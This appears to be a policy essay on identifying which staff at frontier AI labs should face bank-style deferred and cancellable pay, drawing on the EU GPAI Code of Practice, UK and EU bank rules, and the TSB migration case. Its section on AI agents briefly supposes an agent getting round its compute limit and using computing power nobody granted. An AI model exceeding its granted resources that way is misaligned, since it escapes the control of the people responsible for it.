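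A company that allocates the responsibilities this way, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to meet the measure. A company can also choose another arrangement that suits its structure. Small and medium-sized companies have simpler options, but the example lab is too large to use them.

The arrangement resembles a bank's, where business units take risks, control functions check them and internal audit checks the controls. The executive responsible for monitoring must not also be responsible for activities that may produce severe risks, such as research and product development. At the example lab, the head of research therefore could not also be chief risk officer. Otherwise the same person could want a model released on schedule and have to judge whether the company had tested it enough.

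This rule separates duties but does not restrict financial interests. A chief risk officer who runs neither research nor products could still own enough shares to lose money by stopping a release. The FSB's pay rule for control functions addresses this conflict at banks.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. A safety team could use this to argue for more computing time for its tests. The measure does not require the company to record who may use computing power for a training run, and a supervisor would need that record to identify the research leads.

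### Incentives as a sign of a healthy culture

Measure 8.3 requires a company to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1 take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to severe risks. The code gives seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture. Several concern communication, such as staff surveys and channels for raising concerns. Another is that the company sets incentives and gives staff enough independence "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment" of the risks.

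This example is the closest the code comes to the bank rules, but a company could point to the other six instead. The measure does not define incentives, so promotions or public recognition might count as well as pay. It also refers to "staff involved in systemic risk assessment and mitigation", although the people most likely to take excessive risks are those who launch runs and release products.

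A company could act on this indicator by paying its safety advisers in cash, as Adam Scholl proposed, to make their assessments less biased. To discourage excessive risk-taking, it could also defer the bonuses of people who vote on releases and reduce those bonuses after a serious failure. The code requires neither measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, incentive structures often affect how risk policies operate in practice, but this is too general to help a company choose between the two.

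Another indicator is that the company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about severe risks, for example by demoting them or giving them a poor review. This indicator would not obviously help an OpenAI safety adviser who warned only colleagues and was then not reappointed. The adviser would have a better argument under the indicator on incentives and independence.

### What the code leaves out

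The code contains no rules on deferral, malus or clawback, so a company can sign it without changing how it pays its staff. It also has no pay threshold, so it would not cover the example lab's many highly paid engineers, whom the EU's pay test for banks would cover.

A signatory to the code must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility, and must notify the AI Office of that framework. It could probably satisfy this by writing that operational managers are responsible for the risks of their own research areas. The code does not require companies to send a supervisor a list of names, whereas large UK banks should send their supervisor such a list.

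The AI Office could ask for more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) explains that signatories must record their main risk decisions, keep the documents for at least ten years and provide them on request. These records might show who approved a particular training run, if the company treated the approval as a risk decision.

The serious incident reports required by the code could also provide part of the evidence needed to set a deferral period. A company must report when an incident began and ended, the chain of events behind it and its root cause. It need not give the date of the decision that led to the harm, though the chain of events may reveal it.

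### Measure 8.1 at the example lab

The number of people with a responsibility depends heavily on how the example lab applies the measure. A lab that wanted to give responsibilities to as few of the 50 decision-makers as possible could make a risk committee of three non-executive directors responsible for oversight. The heads of research and product would own the risks, a chief risk officer would monitor the risks, and a head of internal audit would provide assurance. All seven are among the 20 directors and senior managers. The heads of research and product would have to give some responsibilities to operational managers, but they could choose department managers who are not among the 50.

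A lab that wanted to assign responsibility widely could include its committees and safety advisers, because the code lists "relevant operational teams" among the levels that may hold responsibilities. The lab could also include the heads of functions such as security, and make each research lead responsible for the risks of their own runs.

| Group | People | Narrow allocation | Wide allocation |
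|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and senior managers | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Training committee | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Release committee | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Safety advisory group | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Heads of functions such as security and legal | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Research leads | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **50** | **7** | **37** |

The lab could plausibly defend either allocation. The wide one includes all 30 decision-makers below senior management, while the EU's role test for banks covers only eight of them. The wide allocation leaves out 13 directors and senior managers because the code, unlike the bank rules, does not include people for their seniority alone.

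The narrow allocation might not include the chief executive. The code lets the company choose "suitable" executives as risk owners, and its examples are the heads of research and product. At OpenAI, an allocation without the chief executive would leave out the most important decision-maker.

### The research lead who launches a run

The research leads are the hardest group to place. Under the code, executives assign ownership of risk to operational managers who oversee part of the risky work, such as a specific research domain. If five of the 12 leads head a research domain, those five fit this description well. The other seven might have a large computing budget but few or no staff, and the lab could argue that their manager owns the risk of any run they launch.

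That would be a reasonable way to assign responsibility, since someone would answer for every run. It would work less well as a basis for pay rules, which are meant to influence the person who takes the risk. The EU test covers a bank trader with a large enough limit as well as the trader's manager, and a research lead who can launch a large run alone is in much the same position as the trader.

A lab could answer that the manager is the better target, because a head of research whose bonus was at stake would watch the leads more closely. This would work only if the manager knew about a run before it started, and at the example lab the manager might not.

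The AI Office would have some basis for demanding a wider allocation of responsibilities. Under the code's recitals, signatories should interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Leaving out someone who can alone start a dangerous run fits poorly with that aim. But Measure 8.1 lets a company allocate responsibilities to suit its structure, and a lab could argue that its heads of research are close enough to the work.

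The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and includes a detailed checklist for companies. Its legal analysis uses two principles of EU law. The principle that a rule should have practical effect favours including research leads, while the principle of proportionality could favour a shorter list.

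### What signatories have done

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared companies' published safety frameworks with the code. The table summarises its findings for four developers covered by signatures to the Safety and Security chapter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Internal councils | No body identified |
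| Support and monitoring | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | AGI Safety Council | No body identified, but risks have owners |
| Audit | Security audits and recommended checks of risk assessments | Independent security audits | Mentioned only as an example of a safeguard | Not mentioned |
| Risk culture | Anonymous reporting channels | Policy for raising concerns | No reporting channel mentioned | Staff can report to government agencies |

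Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filled most of the roles, though not always in the way the code describes. For monitoring, the code calls for an executive who does not run research or products, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied on groups. None of the risk-culture entries mentions pay. The comparison is weak evidence of how companies responded to the code, because the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks it covers were older than the code's final version.

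OpenAI's later document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), is more informative. OpenAI published it in May as the public summary of its safety framework under the code. It gives oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary legally responsible for complying with the code, but does not identify who holds the other three responsibilities.

A subsidiary's board is poorly placed to overrule the group's chief executive. OpenAI also presents major changes to the framework to the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board, which has more power over the company than the subsidiary's board does. A pay rule based on the code's oversight role could identify the Irish directors and miss the people in California who make the decisions.

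Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's AI safety law and other regulatory requirements, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. The Responsible Scaling Officer's powers over development and deployment come from the voluntary policy, so that post is a weak basis for identifying risk takers.

Outside assessments may not push companies towards pay measures either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they have an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk. Its examples of what earns credit for risk culture are risk training and safety drills. A company that deferred its executives' bonuses might get no credit for it.

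OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention staff pay. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, so the versions they give the AI Office could contain pay measures that outsiders cannot see. But a company that had tied its executives' pay to safety would have good reason to publicise it.

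## A test written for AI labs

The existing rules, applied to the same 5,000-person lab, produce lists ranging from seven people to more than 900. Fifty people make or directly shape that lab's decisions on training, release and safety.

| Rule | People on the list | Decision-makers included, out of 50 | People with no direct part in the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank test, role test only | 28 | 28 | 0 |
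| EU bank test, after likely exclusions | 900 to 928 | 28 to 50 | 850 to 900 |
| EU investment-firm test, after likely exclusions | At least 900 | Up to 50 | At least 850 |
| UK bank test | 28 to 43 | 28 to 43 | 0, if the lab leaves off high earners without authority |
| US 2016 proposal, top 5 per cent | 270 | About 29 or more | 220 to 241 |
| US 2016 proposal, top 2 per cent | 120 | About 23 or more | 70 to 97 |
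| EU code of practice | 7 to 37 | 7 to 37 | 0, apart from any department managers the lab chooses |

The pay tests fail because pay at a lab is a poor guide to authority. A low threshold includes hundreds of engineers, and a high one can miss most of the people the test should identify. The role tests do better, but they work only when someone has clear authority over something the rule names, such as a loan, a trade or a new product. The bank role test misses the same 22 people each time: the training committee, the safety advisers and the research leads. The code of practice covers all 22 only if the lab chooses to assign responsibility widely.

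### Four criteria

A test for labs could keep the EU directive's starting point, which puts every director and senior manager on the list. It would then add anyone who meets at least one of these criteria:

1. Training runs: the person has authority to take, approve or veto a decision to start or continue a training run above a set limit, or votes on a committee with that authority.
2. Releases: the person has authority to take, approve or veto a decision to make a model available to the public, to customers or inside the lab, or to let it reach outside systems during testing. Voting members of a committee with that authority also count.
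3. Safety sign-off: the person has authority to take, approve or veto the judgement that the lab has tested and reduced a model's risks enough to proceed. Anyone who signs an assessment or recommendation that the lab's procedures require before that judgement also counts.
4. Heads of groups: the person heads a group whose members can each commit computing power to training, and their combined authority passes the limit in the first criterion.

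The words "take, approve or veto" come from the European Commission's criterion for bank lending. The veto matters at least as much at a lab, because someone who can hold back a frontier pretraining run has as much influence over the risk as someone who can start it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

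The second criterion avoids the phrase "new product" because a lab could call almost any model an update. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) addresses the same problem in disclosure rules by proposing to cover any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whatever the company calls it. The release criterion could borrow that definition, which would also spare the lab from listing everyone who approves a minor fix. The clause on testing is there because of the Hugging Face incident.

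Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording also limits the test to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This threshold excludes small companies and separates the choice of companies from the harder choice of which people to cover.

At the example lab, the draft gives this result:

| Group | People | On the list | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and senior managers | 20 | 20 | The directive's starting point |
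| Training committee | 4 | 4 | Criterion 1 |
| Release committee | 4 | 4 | Criterion 2 |
| Safety advisory group | 6 | 6 | Criterion 3, because they sign a required recommendation |
| Heads of functions such as security and legal | 4 | 4 | Criterion 3, if the lab requires their assessment |
| Research leads | 12 | 12 | Criterion 1 |
| **Total** | **50** | **50** | |

This match is weak evidence for the draft because the wording of the criteria follows the description of the lab. It does show that a short rule can cover all 50 people without a pay test. It also shows which entries could easily be lost. If the lab did not require its head of legal to assess a release, the rule would cover that person only if they were also a senior manager.

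The fourth criterion adds nobody at the lab as it is currently organized. It is meant to stop a lab from dividing authority into small pieces. If the lab split one research lead's computing budget equally among ten team members, all ten might stay below the limit, but the lead would remain on the list as head of the group.

"Authority" also needs a definition. An engineer who administers the computers may be able to start any job on them, just as a bank's IT staff may be able to alter a payment. The draft should count only what the lab's rules allow a person to do. If the lab has no rule about who may start a large run, everyone with access should count as having authority. That could put hundreds of people on the list, and the lab could shorten it the same week by writing the rule.

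### Setting the training limit

A bank measures a loan against its capital because capital determines how large a loss the bank can absorb, but a lab's capital has no such link to how much harm the public can absorb. The limit for training runs therefore needs another unit, which could be the share of the lab's computing budget, the amount of computing power, or the capability the lab expects from the run.

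A threshold set as a share of the budget looks closest to the bank rule, and the US exposure test suggests 0.5 per cent a year. But AI budgets grow very fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. A 0.5 per cent threshold would have been about $2.2 million in 2023 and would be about $200 million now. A research lead with $60 million a year to spend would have been far over the threshold in 2023 and would be far under it now, even though the lead could do more damage now.

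Using a share of the budget usefully limits the number of people covered, since no more than 200 can each control a separate 0.5 per cent. A fixed amount of computing power sets no such limit, because the number of people who can command it grows as the lab does.

A fixed amount of compute tracks the danger more closely than a spending limit does. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. At a lab with Anthropic's spending, someone could therefore launch a 10^26 run alone and stay below the $200 million limit. The chip figures are assumptions, but they would have to be substantially wrong to change the conclusion.

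California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, as 机器之心 notes. Anthropic has given a strong reason not to copy that threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. With a limit of 10^26, the first criterion would have missed people whose only authority was to approve those runs.

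The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead since June, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The EU AI Act already uses 10^25 as the threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

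Lowering the threshold to 10^25 may only help for a while. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limit on its internal pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. If algorithms keep improving, dangerous runs will eventually fall below 10^25 as well.

Computing power may remain informative for a while. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its released models, so the largest could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov also guessed that the new methods of 2026 are worth about three times as much computing power, so a run that needed 3 × 10^26 operations with the old methods would still need 10^26 with the new ones. This is an outside observer's estimate from published curves, so the multiple could easily be wrong. If it is right, a regulator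 would have to cut a limit of 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one such year to catch runs of the same strength.

Many new methods also help little in small runs and much more in large ones, Tom Davidson writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his example, which uses invented numbers, a method improves efficiency 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 operations and four times in a run of 10^25. Davidson doubts that this will slow AI progress much overall, but it makes a good idea most valuable to someone who can run it at scale. Kaplan likewise considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. The size of one training run no longer means much by itself, which is a reason to count all the computing power a person can use in a year as well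 as their largest single run.

Expected capability is the most important measure and the hardest to use. A lab can forecast it from pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but the forecast can mislead. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities, 137 against 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning. A lab that wanted a short list would also have a reason to forecast low. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly warn that if dangerous capabilities trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them.

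The draft could therefore list anyone who can commit a single run of at least 10^25 operations or use at least 0.5 per cent of the lab's annual computing budget for research. The regulator would review the first figure every year. Expected capability could add people to the list but not remove them. If the lab's own safety framework required a fresh risk assessment before a smaller run, such as more reinforcement learning on an existing model, whoever approved that run would also be listed.

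The lead with $60 million a year would exceed the annual limit at a lab that spends $10 billion on research computing. If the budget grew to $40 billion, the lead would fall below it but would stay on the list as long as they could put about $14 million into one run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several disputes about how to count training compute, such as whether to include the compute used to produce synthetic data and whether a run that fails and restarts counts twice. Most of these matter less here, because the test measures how much compute a person may commit, not how much a finished model consumed. If a restart needs more compute, the person who can authorise it has more authority. Labs would still have an incentive to stay just under the threshold. A lab could cap every lead at 9 × 10^24 operations a run, and the test would then have to rely on the annual limit and the criterion for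 heads of groups to cover those leads.

### The researcher with the idea

Suppose a researcher devises a training method that makes the next model far more capable. The researcher approves nothing and controls little computing power, so the draft leaves them off the list. If Kaplan is right about where progress comes from, this person may have done more to create the risk than anyone on the training committee.

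A UK bank would find it harder to ignore such a person, because the PRA expects banks to list anyone who can create a material risk. The PRA adds that its view of which roles belong on the list may change. A lab that read this expectation broadly would have to consider listing its best researchers.

The case for leaving the researcher off is still better . 

A researcher's method does no harm until someone with authority decides to use it in a large run, and that person is on the list. Nobody can predict which of a thousand researchers will have the important idea, so a lab that wanted to cover the right one would have to list them all, which repeats the fault of the pay tests. Cutting the researcher's pay after a disaster would also punish them for someone else's decision. The bank criterion for new products likewise covers whoever approves a product, and the inventor is on the list only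 for some other reason.

### Advisers, overrides and delegates

The lab has to hear a safety adviser before it acts, even if the adviser has no vote, whereas it doesn't have to hear the researcher. The third criterion therefore covers people who sign a required recommendation, but not others who work on it. The example lab might have a hundred engineers who run the tests behind the recommendation, and none of them would be on the list.

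A lab could avoid this part of the criterion by abolishing the formal recommendation and asking the same six people for their opinions informally. The drawback for a lab that publishes a safety framework is that it would usually have to revise the framework publicly.

An executive who overrides a committee, as OpenAI's chief executive can, is easy to identify and is already on the list. It is harder to decide whose pay the lab should cut if a release goes wrong after an override. The draft should treat the override as the executive's own decision, so that advisers who recommended against the release lose no pay. The lab would need to keep a record of what they recommended.

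The UK terms need a change to cover delegation. A chief executive might hand one release decision to a colleague for a week. Under the three-month exemption, the colleague's bonus would not be deferred, even though they had made one of the most important decisions of the year. The draft would apply to anyone who used the authority, however briefly they held it.

### AI agents that launch experiments

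AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and some can start experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the labs divide their computing power. An AI agent has no bonus to defer, so a pay rule has to apply to the person responsible for the agent.

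The draft can treat an agent's authority as belonging to whoever set its computing limit. An engineer who runs 40 agents, each allowed $2 million of computing a year, would have a combined authority of $80 million. That is above the $50 million threshold at a lab with a $10 billion budget, so the engineer would be on the list as if they headed a group of 40 people. The rule could also have the surprising result of listing a platform manager who has never chosen an experiment. If the manager gave each of 5,000 agents a default allowance of $20,000, the total would be $100 million.

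That outcome is defensible, because the default allowance is itself a decision about risk. The method fails when an agent gets round its limit and uses computing power that nobody granted, because no person made that decision. The closest responsible person is probably the head of security, who is on the list for other reasons. More broadly, a rule about people's pay can influence less as people make fewer decisions, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms.

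### Redrawn committees

A lab can change its list by changing who makes decisions, and some of those changes would be improvements. If the example lab's chief executive took over every training and release decision, both committees would lose their powers and the 12 research leads could no longer start large runs. The list would shrink from 50 people to 30, leaving the directors and senior managers, the safety advisers and the heads of functions. Accountability would be clearer, but one person would hold all the power that the committees had shared.

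Other changes would evade the test. A lab could fill a committee with junior staff who had little variable pay to lose, while senior colleagues made the decision beforehand. It could also split a large run between two committees so that neither exceeded the limit, or move the decision to a subsidiary.

Courts and regulators have tools for dealing with evasion. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the common control tests in banking regulation, which treat linked companies as one, and similar doctrines in corporate and labour law. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Their argument concerns companies that split their spending between legal entities, and it is weaker for committees, because firms often reorganise committees for ordinary reasons. It would help if the draft counted runs that contribute to the same model together, and kept anyone who held authority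 at any point in the year on the list for that year.

### A log of decisions

Several of these cases depend on knowing who actually made the decision. A lab could keep a log that records, for each covered decision, the date, the computing power or model involved, who took, approved or vetoed it, and what the required advisers recommended. The bank rules already rely on related records. The European Commission reasoned that supervisors and auditors could not review a bank's list of material risk-takers without a record of its assessments, including its assessments of high earners it left off.

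The log would describe what happened rather than what the organisation chart prescribed. If the lab recorded them honestly, it would include the delegate who held authority for a week and the senior colleague whose instructions a committee always followed. It would also give the date of each decision, which is half the evidence a regulator would need to set a deferral period.

The log cannot replace the criteria. It records decisions that people made, so it would not list someone who could have stopped a dangerous run but never looked at it. It also comes too late, because staff need to know at the start of the year whether the lab will defer their bonuses. The lab could draw up a provisional list from the criteria in January and add people from the log in December, if everyone's contract had warned them that making a covered decision makes them subject to the deferral terms.

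People might also avoid the log by giving their approval aloud and letting somebody else write it down, since an entry could put them on the list. Training runs can be checked independently, because the software that schedules jobs on the lab's computers normally records who submitted each one. If the scheduler shows eleven runs above the limit and the log shows nine, two approvals are missing from the log. Releases leave a similar record in the systems that make a model available, but safety judgements don't, so for those the log depends on advisers wanting their warnings written down.

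### Safety staff

Banks must pay control staff independently of the business they check. The six safety advisers at the example lab do the work of a control function, but no one is required to classify them as one. The draft must specify whether they belong on the list and, if so, how their pay should be set.

The argument for including advisers is that their judgement affects the decisions that matter. If an adviser recommends a release after a careless review, the harm is just as great when someone else casts the vote. The prospect of malus would give advisers a reason to check their work again. There is a precedent in banking, where the heads of control functions count as material risk-takers. Leaving advisers off the list would also encourage the lab to move difficult judgements to them.

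The argument against is that ordinary bank terms could worsen their conflict of interest. Consider an adviser under the UK rules with a salary of £300,000 and variable pay of £400,000 a year. The lab must defer £160,000 of each award over four years and pay £200,000 of it in shares. It might make the deferred part entirely shares and pay the other £40,000 of shares at once, which the PRA expects staff to keep for a year. After four awards, the adviser would hold £440,000 in shares that they could not sell. If they recommended stopping a release and this lowered the share price by 10 per cent, they would lose £44,000.

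This could be better or worse than today, depending on whether bank terms replace the lab's usual share awards or are added to them. The reviewer in the earlier example held €2 million of shares and stood to lose €200,000, so replacing those awards with bank terms would reduce the conflict. Adding bank terms to the awards would increase it, because an adviser at a listed company who could otherwise sell shares would have to keep them.

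Adam Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash would remove the loss altogether, and the lab could still defer the £160,000. It could cancel the money after a careless review, but a fall in the share price would cost the adviser nothing. The PRA has confirmed that deferred cash can earn interest, so the adviser need not lose value by waiting.

The commenter who relayed the objection about convincing signals also relayed a social reason for paying evaluators in shares. Colleagues may take a costly warning more seriously from evaluators who own shares like everyone else, because they belong to the same tribe. Cash pay would mark evaluators out as a separate, perhaps rival, group. Another reader replied that a company's risk management is already broken if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost them, and that the company should act on the estimate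 of the risk. The first commenter agreed but did not expect companies to reach that ideal.

Which of them is right depends on where warnings fail. Cash helps if evaluators see a danger and keep quiet, but it does little if they speak up and executives ignore them. In that case, the executives' pay matters more. Published evidence does not establish which failure is more common. The draft also puts the executives on the list, so the two remedies can work together.

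Other replies suggested more radical schemes. One reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then paying them a huge prize. Another answered that this would exclude anyone without other income and leave the rest short of money, which could give others leverage over them. A third imagined shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Such shares would align the adviser's interest with the public's better than cash does, but someone would have to judge the outcome, possibly decades later.

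Cost is a weak objection to paying a group of only six advisers in cash. If a mid-level employee receives $600,000 in shares a year, as the reader guesses, paying all six in cash instead would cost the lab about $3.6 million a year. The shares that advisers already own when they join are a larger problem. The lab could buy these back, which at €2 million per adviser would cost €12 million for the whole group.

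Deferred cash gives an adviser a financial reason to object to every release, because they lose money after a harmful one and gain nothing from a successful one. At a company where the chief executive decides on reappointment, fear of losing their place in the group may balance this, but no rule should rely on that fear. Malus can also discourage an adviser from reporting something they missed before a release, because doing so would put their own deferred pay at risk. The lab should therefore cut an adviser's pay only for careless or dishonest work, never for an honest judgement that proved wrong, and should promise to cut nothing when an adviser promptly reports their own mistake.

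## Enforcement by a regulator

A lab could adopt the whole draft test and then never cut anyone's pay. Silicon Valley Bank's pay committee had the power to cut bonuses but did not. A British bank that did the same would know that its supervisor might ask why and can fine both the bank and individual managers.

### What a bank supervisor does with the list

Each year, large UK banks fill in a set of tables called a remuneration policy statement. One table, which they send partway through the year, is a draft list of material risk takers. Another lists the high earners a bank proposes to leave off, and dates from when the PRA approved exclusions in advance. Five respondents to the 2024 consultation wanted the tables simplified or removed, but the regulators postponed that decision. In the meantime, the PRA and FCA use the statements to monitor whether banks follow the pay rules and how the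 rules affect behaviour.

The statements matter more now because the regulators have dropped some of their advance checks. Banks used to notify the PRA before paying a retention award, a bonus meant to stop someone from leaving. They now disclose it in the statement, so the bank may already have promised the award by the time a supervisor objects. But under the PRA's rules, a well-paid risk taker's contract terms are void if they break certain pay requirements, so the employee could not enforce a promise to pay a large bonus without deferral.

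After an incident, the supervisor turns from the list to particular people. It can ask who was responsible for the area that failed, whether the bank has frozen their unpaid awards, and how it decided whether to cut them. But the bank decides which incidents are serious enough for a formal assessment of who was accountable. When two respondents asked whether every bad outcome needed one, the PRA left the matter to firms. An AI lab with the same discretion could decide that a near miss needed no assessment, even though near misses may be most of the evidence a supervisor of AI labs ever gets.

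### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

The pay rules work alongside the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to UK banks since March 2016 and makes named people answerable for parts of the business. Anyone taking a top post, such as chief executive or chief risk officer, needs the regulators' approval first. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how those responsibilities fit together.

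The certification part covers less senior staff who could do significant harm, including material risk takers. The bank, rather than the regulators, must certify every year that each of them is fit for the job.

Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. Rule 2 requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. A failure at the bank does not by itself break this rule, because the regulator has to show which reasonable steps the manager failed to take. Managers can delegate work, but they must choose an appropriate person and oversee them.

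Since October 2025, firms' duty to consider pay cuts after a bad outcome has extended to accountable managers up the chain of responsibility. Two respondents to the PRA's consultation asked how to apply this when the connection is unclear, for example when a market shock contributed, but the PRA left that for firms to decide.

Banks must also make senior managers accountable for fixing the problems the PRA has identified, and record who is responsible for each material or urgent one. Two respondents worried that linking these problems to managers' formal responsibilities would encourage a "tick-list" mentality. The rule would still suit AI labs. If a regulator told a lab to test its agents more thoroughly before giving them internet access, the lab would have to record who was responsible for meeting the request, and that person's bonus would depend partly on the result.

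Enforcement against individuals is slow. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* cites official figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, six years after the regime began. The government and the regulators now want to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). They made the first changes in April 2026. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026), a later phase, which depends on legislation, includes a more proportionate replacement for the certification part of the regime. The certification part covers most material risk takers.

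### TSB's failed migration

The failure of TSB's new computer system in 2018 led to fines on the bank, a fine on one executive and cuts to senior staff's pay. TSB was a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. It had separated from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015, and TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's system. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would build and run it.

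TSB first planned to move in November 2017, a date it later acknowledged was "based on very little information", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank. In September 2017, almost a month before it finished a new plan, it dropped that date and announced a move in early 2018. The new plan soon fell behind too, and TSB departed from its own testing principles to keep to the schedule.

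The new system used two data centres at the same time, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together, but in the weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Nobody documented the decision or took it to a more senior level, because the IT department did not see it as a risk. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together cut off customers who were using the app and internet banking.

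Several groups approved the move in the space of two weeks.

| Date in 2018 | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Board | Gave Lloyds formal notice, which committed TSB to the move |
| 18 April | Board | Considered a 972-page memo recommending the move and set up a sub-committee to authorise it |
| 19 April | Board sub-committee | Authorised a group of executives, the "Executive Gold Team", to start |
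| 20 April | Executive Gold Team | Decided to start the move |
| 22 April | Board sub-committee | Authorised the team to complete it |

Once TSB had moved its data, it was practically impossible to go back. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to fix them completely. The move cost the bank £330 million, including compensation and fraud losses, and about 80,000 customers left during the year, according to City A.M.'s *TSB to pay former boss £800,000 this year* (2019).

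In December 2022 the PRA fined TSB £18.9 million for failures in managing its risks and its supplier, and the FCA fined it £29.75 million. The total of £48.65 million was after a 30 per cent discount for settling, according to the Bank of England.

### The fine on one executive

Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and the senior manager responsible for its IT and its relationship with SABIS. He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, but the PRA's case against him rested on what he checked before TSB's IT migration.

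On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the system would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, four of which it considered critical. Three of these had confirmed they were ready, and the fourth did so on 10 April. Most of the confirmations mentioned outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he gave the board a one-paragraph assurance that SABIS was prepared, adding that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

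The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded in its *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca, dated 13 April, that he had broken Conduct Rule 2. He had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job, even though some services had already moved to the new system and run into problems. He had also relied too heavily on SABIS's letter. The PRA did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly.

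To set a fine, the PRA first removes any profit the person made from the breach, then adds a percentage of one year's income based on how serious the breach was. Abarca had made no profit, so his fine began at 15 per cent of his £777,357 income, or £116,600. The PRA found no reason to adjust this, and the discount for settling reduced it to £81,620, about a tenth of his income.

The PRA fined him for the assurance he gave. The board, its sub-committee and the Executive Gold Team decided to go ahead, relying on what he had told them. This supports the draft's third criterion, which covers anyone who signs an assessment that the lab requires before it proceeds. A test limited to people with a vote could have missed the person whose signature the PRA thought mattered most.

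### What happened to pay

TSB acted on pay long before the regulators reached a conclusion. Its 2018 accounts show that it made no performance awards for that year, although it gave staff outside the executive committee £1,500 each for their work on the recovery. In September 2018, five months after the migration, the pay committee froze the unpaid Sabadell Integration Awards, which TSB describes as relating to the migration. It also held back other awards until the investigations ended.

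The chief executive, Paul Pester, left that month. He voluntarily gave up awards with a grant value of £2 million, more than 24 times Abarca's fine. He was due up to £1.24 million in notice pay, which TSB would reduce if he found another job.

The final cuts came after the fines on the bank. TSB's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022* (2023), signed six weeks after the fines, reports that the pay committee considered every senior employee closely involved in the migration. The committee cancelled all their outstanding integration awards and other performance awards from that period. These awards created a conflict like the one Scholl described at AI labs, because some senior staff stood to gain from a project while helping to judge whether it was ready. The PRA did not mention the awards in its reasons for fining Abarca.

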